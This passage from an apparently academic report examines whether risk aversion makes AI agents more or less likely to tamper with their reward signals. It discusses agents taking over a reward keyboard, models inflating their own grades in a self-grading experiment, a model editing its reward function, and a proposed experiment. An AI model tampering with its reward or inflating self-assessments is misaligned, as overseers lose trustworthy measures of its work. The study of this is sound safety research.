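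Evidence can also remove the protection. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to the keyboard and satisfaction models. Someone then knocks the keyboard by accident, and the reward jumps to 1 although the operators are unhappy. If the satisfaction model gave this only a 1% chance, the agent's confidence in the keyboard model rises to 99%. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent stops considering the satisfaction model and takes over the keyboard. With $\beta = 0.995$, it holds back, but a second accident would raise its confidence to 99.99%, and it would then take over the keyboard.

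The safety theorems can still apply if the agent has never taken over the keyboard, because it cannot rule out that doing so would end its rewards. That protection weakens if, for example, a technician acting as mentor resets the reward counter during maintenance and nothing bad follows, because the agent then has evidence that resetting it is safe. A larger $L$ can extend the protection of Golden Handcuffs to later occurrences of the same event, but not indefinitely. Both theorems would still cover simple events that the technician had not caused, such as a reset outside working hours.

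## Risk attitudes and tampering in trained systems

The argument applies to an existing system only if that system pursues its reward signal and is averse to risk in that signal. Researchers have evidence on each condition, but it comes from different models and different kinds of payoff. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

### Whether trained agents want reward

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent can learn from reward without wanting it. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm makes that action more likely. On Turner's account, this strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and that computation need not refer to reward. A model rewarded for correct proofs might come to care about proofs, or about pleasing its users, and score equally well either way.

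Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. This definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. A later note limits Turner's essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives and do not plan with a model of the environment.

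Some of the replies concern algorithms outside that limit. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. An agent that searches possible futures for the one with the most reward, like the standard agent in Everitt and colleagues' analysis, pursues reward by construction.

Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments, that an agent is unlikely to learn to seek reward early in training because it has no concept of reward yet. A language model learns about reward, and about AIs that seek it, from pretraining text, so RL could strengthen a tendency that is already there. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still predicts that RL will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

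The argument about risk can apply to the agent or to the algorithm that trains it. An agent that pursues reward and avoids risk might tamper at the first opportunity, even if it never had one in training. If only the algorithm is risk-averse, the agent has to tamper by chance during training before the algorithm can reinforce tampering. An algorithm that takes the square root of each return before updating the agent will favour the jammed signal in the earlier example, regardless of the agent's goals.

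### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested whether language models would inflate their own grades. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward measured actual performance and the model gave no grade.
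- In the "honest" condition, the model graded its own answer, but the reward still measured actual performance.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the selfgrade condition, it was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews. Summaries had an inflation of about 0.55 even in the honest condition, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

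These results show that training can teach a model to tamper, but they do not show that reward is the model's goal. The selfgrade condition did not reward accuracy, so the models never had to choose between reward and the task. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, which would make high grades more common even in a model with no goals.

The experiment also can't show whether risk aversion matters. A grade of 1 always gave the model a reward of 1 and carried no penalty, so tampering dominated honest grading whatever the model's attitude to risk. Testing the conjecture about a "sure-thing payoff" would require honest rewards that have the same average on every task but vary more on some tasks than on others.

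Tampering was much rarer in an earlier experiment at Anthropic, where it meant editing the reward function. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks and then gave it access to its own reward function. The model edited the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Much of what people call reward hacking in language models, such as hardcoding test answers, is gaming rather than tampering. Even an agent that investigates how its scorer works may only be curious, which is not evidence of risk aversion.

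### How current models treat gambles

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty equivalents by offering language models a choice between a coin flip and a sure amount. In one test, the coin flip paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount was a whole number of tokens from 5 to 15. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at around 10, which gives a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

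OpenAI's full-size models became more risk-neutral with each generation tested. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Their evidence is that early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the options together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

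The tokens had no use outside the game, so they are closer to an observed reward than money is. When nine models from several developers chose for themselves, eight had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 or more, while Claude Opus 5 had one of 9.10. In the closest available test, most current models therefore show no aversion to risk in points.

Many models became more cautious when the prompt attached a consequence to the tokens, such as extra computing power for the model or money for a person. Of 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of these consequences. These results suggest that some models treat tokens differently when the tokens can buy resources, so an experiment on tampering should specify what the reward can be used for.

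Larger stakes also made some models more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues offered coin flips that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times an average payoff, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The table compares several models' risk premiums with the predictions of two utility functions.

| Model or utility function | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Near zero | Within 4% of zero |
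| GPT-5.6 Sol | Near zero | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Square-root utility | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| CARA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | About 1% | About 50% |

Neither CARA nor square-root utility fits the cautious models exactly, but the models' premiums grow far more slowly than a CARA agent's would. This difference matters over long runs because the extra incentive to tamper adds up from task to task under CARA but tends to fade under square-root utility.

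Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote realistic scenarios in which a bad result triggers a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. Models that were cautious in these scenarios stayed cautious when the wording changed, perhaps because they treated the threshold for the consequence as one they must never cross. Warning a model that the run will end if tampering is detected might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this.

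All the gambles had even odds, but tampering may offer a small chance of a large reward or a large chance of a small one. An agent's choices between lotteries also may not predict what it does in a real task. Mikaelson and colleagues leave the link between risk attitudes and reward hacking to future research.

### Training models to avoid risk

Researchers can make a language model choose cautiously. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes representing astronomical quantities of resources, up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question offered a choice between a "cooperate" option with a good chance of a smaller payment and a "rebel" option with a lower chance of a far larger one.

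| Training method | How it works | Rate of cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | A vector added to the model's internal activity shifts its choices | 39% |

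Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other sizes of Qwen and in Gemma and Llama models. But even the best-trained models took the risky option in about 30% of cases, which Zhang and colleagues do not consider reliable enough for a safeguard.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses a written description of the desired character rather than training on gambles. A copy of the model reads statements such as "I am risk-averse" and acts as the teacher, and the student learns to respond as the teacher does without seeing the description. Four Qwen and Gemma models were trained this way on 960 open-ended situations, with no menus of numerical gambles. When the tests changed the original format, for example by placing the choice within a larger task, the best students on the two Qwen models chose as a CARA agent would in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models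 trained directly on gambles. The Gemma models trained on gambles did at least as well as the character-trained ones.

As a side effect, character training also made all four models more likely to express a preference for immediate reward over later reward. A model that acted on this preference might have less reason to spend many steps securing its reward channel, but more reason to use a quick exploit. The tests did not include tampering.

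These methods make models risk-averse about money and other resources, and such a model can still be risk-neutral about reward. A training proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs*, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, would produce exactly this combination. Developers would pay the AI according to its return, with the payment set so that the AI's expected utility rises in a straight line with its expected return. For a CARA agent and a return $G$ between 0 and 100, one such payment in dollars is

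$$x(G) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1 - 0.009\,G).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a return of 100 pays about 230 dollars, a return of 50 pays about 60, and a return of 0 pays nothing. The agent values an even chance of 230 dollars or nothing at only 60 dollars, far below the average payment of 115. It therefore values an even chance of a return of 100 or 0 exactly as much as a certain return of 50, so risk aversion gives it no extra incentive to steady its reward. If the payment depends on observed reward, the agent still has the ordinary incentive to tamper, because a higher reward brings more money.

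CVaR fine-tuning is closer to what the argument requires, because it applies risk aversion to reward itself. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RA-RLHF, a method by Chaudhary and colleagues that aims to prevent rare but harmful outputs by training a language model to improve its lowest returns instead of its average. If a model trained this way found a reliable exploit, the algorithm would give the exploit more credit for avoiding bad scores than ordinary training would.

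### Risk attitudes that nobody trained

An agent designed only to maximize expected reward can still act cautiously or recklessly. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents with a budget that grows with their rewards and shrinks with their losses. An agent that runs out must stop and forgo all later rewards, but it never has to cover losses beyond its budget.

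A low budget can make an agent more or less cautious, depending on how much time it has left. It tends to choose whatever keeps it running when it has a long time ahead, but it can ignore large losses that it will never bear when little time is left. An agent with a large enough budget maximizes expected reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the survival-seeking behaviour risk-averse, but they point out that the usual definition concerns the shape of a utility function.

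In one example, an AI assistant must stop if the user's satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 to satisfaction and a 10% chance of subtracting 20, for an average change of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100, for an average change of 4.5. If satisfaction is at 10 and this is the last exchange, the assistant can lose only 10 either way. The averages then become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer.

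The same limit weakens penalties for tampering. Suppose an agent with a budget of 20 has one step left. Honest work adds 5 for certain, while tampering has a 25% chance of adding 100 and otherwise brings a penalty of 1,000. The full penalty would make tampering worth −725 on average. But the agent can lose only 20, so tampering is worth 10 on average, and the agent chooses it over honest work. Raising the penalty to a million would not change that choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that designers should instead reward an alternative that cannot lead to the unwanted outcome. In this example, honest work would have to add more than 10.

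An agent with a long time horizon might have a different reason to tamper. If its budget depends on observed reward, a steady false reward would also guarantee that it keeps running. A budget of real money or computing power would remove this reason, because falsifying the reward would not increase the budget.

Training objectives can also favour risk. Some reward only the best of several attempts, so a failed attempt doesn't lower the reward as long as another succeeds. In the running example, four attempts at honest work have a 94% chance of returning 100 at least once. The best of the four averages 95, compared with 60 for a single attempt. This objective strongly favours honest work over a signal jammed at 55.

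Training on the best of four can also make unreliable tampering more attractive. If a failed attempt returns nothing, this training favours tampering once each attempt has a 53% chance of success, compared with 60% for ordinary training. If failure returns 30, the threshold is instead higher for training on the best of four, at 48% compared with 43%. Whether language-model training favours risk therefore depends on the objective. Africa and Ting's training maximized average reward, so it favoured neither safe nor risky rewards.

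### An experiment that would test the argument

No published experiment appears to vary an agent's risk aversion and measure how often it tampers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) concerns a related remedy, giving less weight to uncertain rewards. This might help when it is unclear what a reward means. But if the discount depended only on how much the reward varied, it would penalize honest work with noisy rewards and not tampering that produced a steady reward.

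A direct test could put agents with different degrees of risk aversion in the same environment and give them the same way to tamper. The experimenters would separately vary how much reward an agent gives up to tamper and what happens if tampering fails. The table shows what each agent should do if honest work earns a reward of 100 or 20 with equal probability and successful tampering earns 100.

| Condition | Risk-neutral | CARA, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
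|---|---|---|
| Tampering always works and costs nothing | Tamper | Tamper |
| Tampering always works but costs 50 | Work honestly | Tamper |
| The same, but honest work always returns 60 | Work honestly | Work honestly |
| Tampering works 70% of the time; failure returns 0 | Tamper | Work honestly |
| Tampering works 30% of the time; failure returns 30 | Work honestly | Tamper |

The third condition is a control that removes the noise from honest work but keeps its average, so if a risk-averse agent still tampered, the tampering would need some other explanation. The last two conditions check whether risk aversion can push the agent either toward tampering or away from it, as the theory predicts.

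Risk aversion changes an agent's choices only if it is strong enough. An agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ would make the same choices as the risk-neutral agent in all five conditions. For example, it would give up at most 47.8 for tampering with a guaranteed outcome, so it would not tamper if it had to give up 50.

Earlier work supplies most of the methods. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports on five agents trained at settings from risk-averse to risk-seeking on repeated choices between a certain and a risky payoff. The agents had different risk premiums, but the one with the neutral setting was slightly risk-averse. Experimenters should therefore measure each agent's premium instead of relying on the setting, and measure it in the reward the agent can tamper with. For language models, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* offers a single model whose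 risk level users can adjust after training, which would avoid comparing models that differ in other ways.

If the experimenters train separate models, caution might also make some of them worse at the task. A less competent agent gets less reward from doing the task honestly, so it has more reason to tamper, whatever its attitude to risk. The predictions should therefore use the returns each agent actually gets. Some models should also receive the same amount of training on an unrelated trait, to separate the effect of risk aversion from the effect of further training.

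The test needs many runs. Uesato and colleagues found that tampering by their standard RL agents varied by 20% across only three runs. With language models, the results also depend on how the choices are presented. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens out of 10 depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or one at a time.

The experimenters could test whether the agent itself wants reward by withholding one way of tampering during training and offering it only afterwards. An agent that had merely learned a habit would have no particular reason to use it. They could also offer Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. A risk-averse agent that chose the reward, and gave up more for a steady reward than a risk-neutral agent did, would have both properties the argument depends on.

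Learning to tamper might also change a model's risk attitudes. *Risk-Averse AIs* calls for a test of whether training AIs to cheat on their tasks makes them less risk-averse about resources. Experimenters could test this in the same models by measuring their risk premiums again after the models had learned to tamper.
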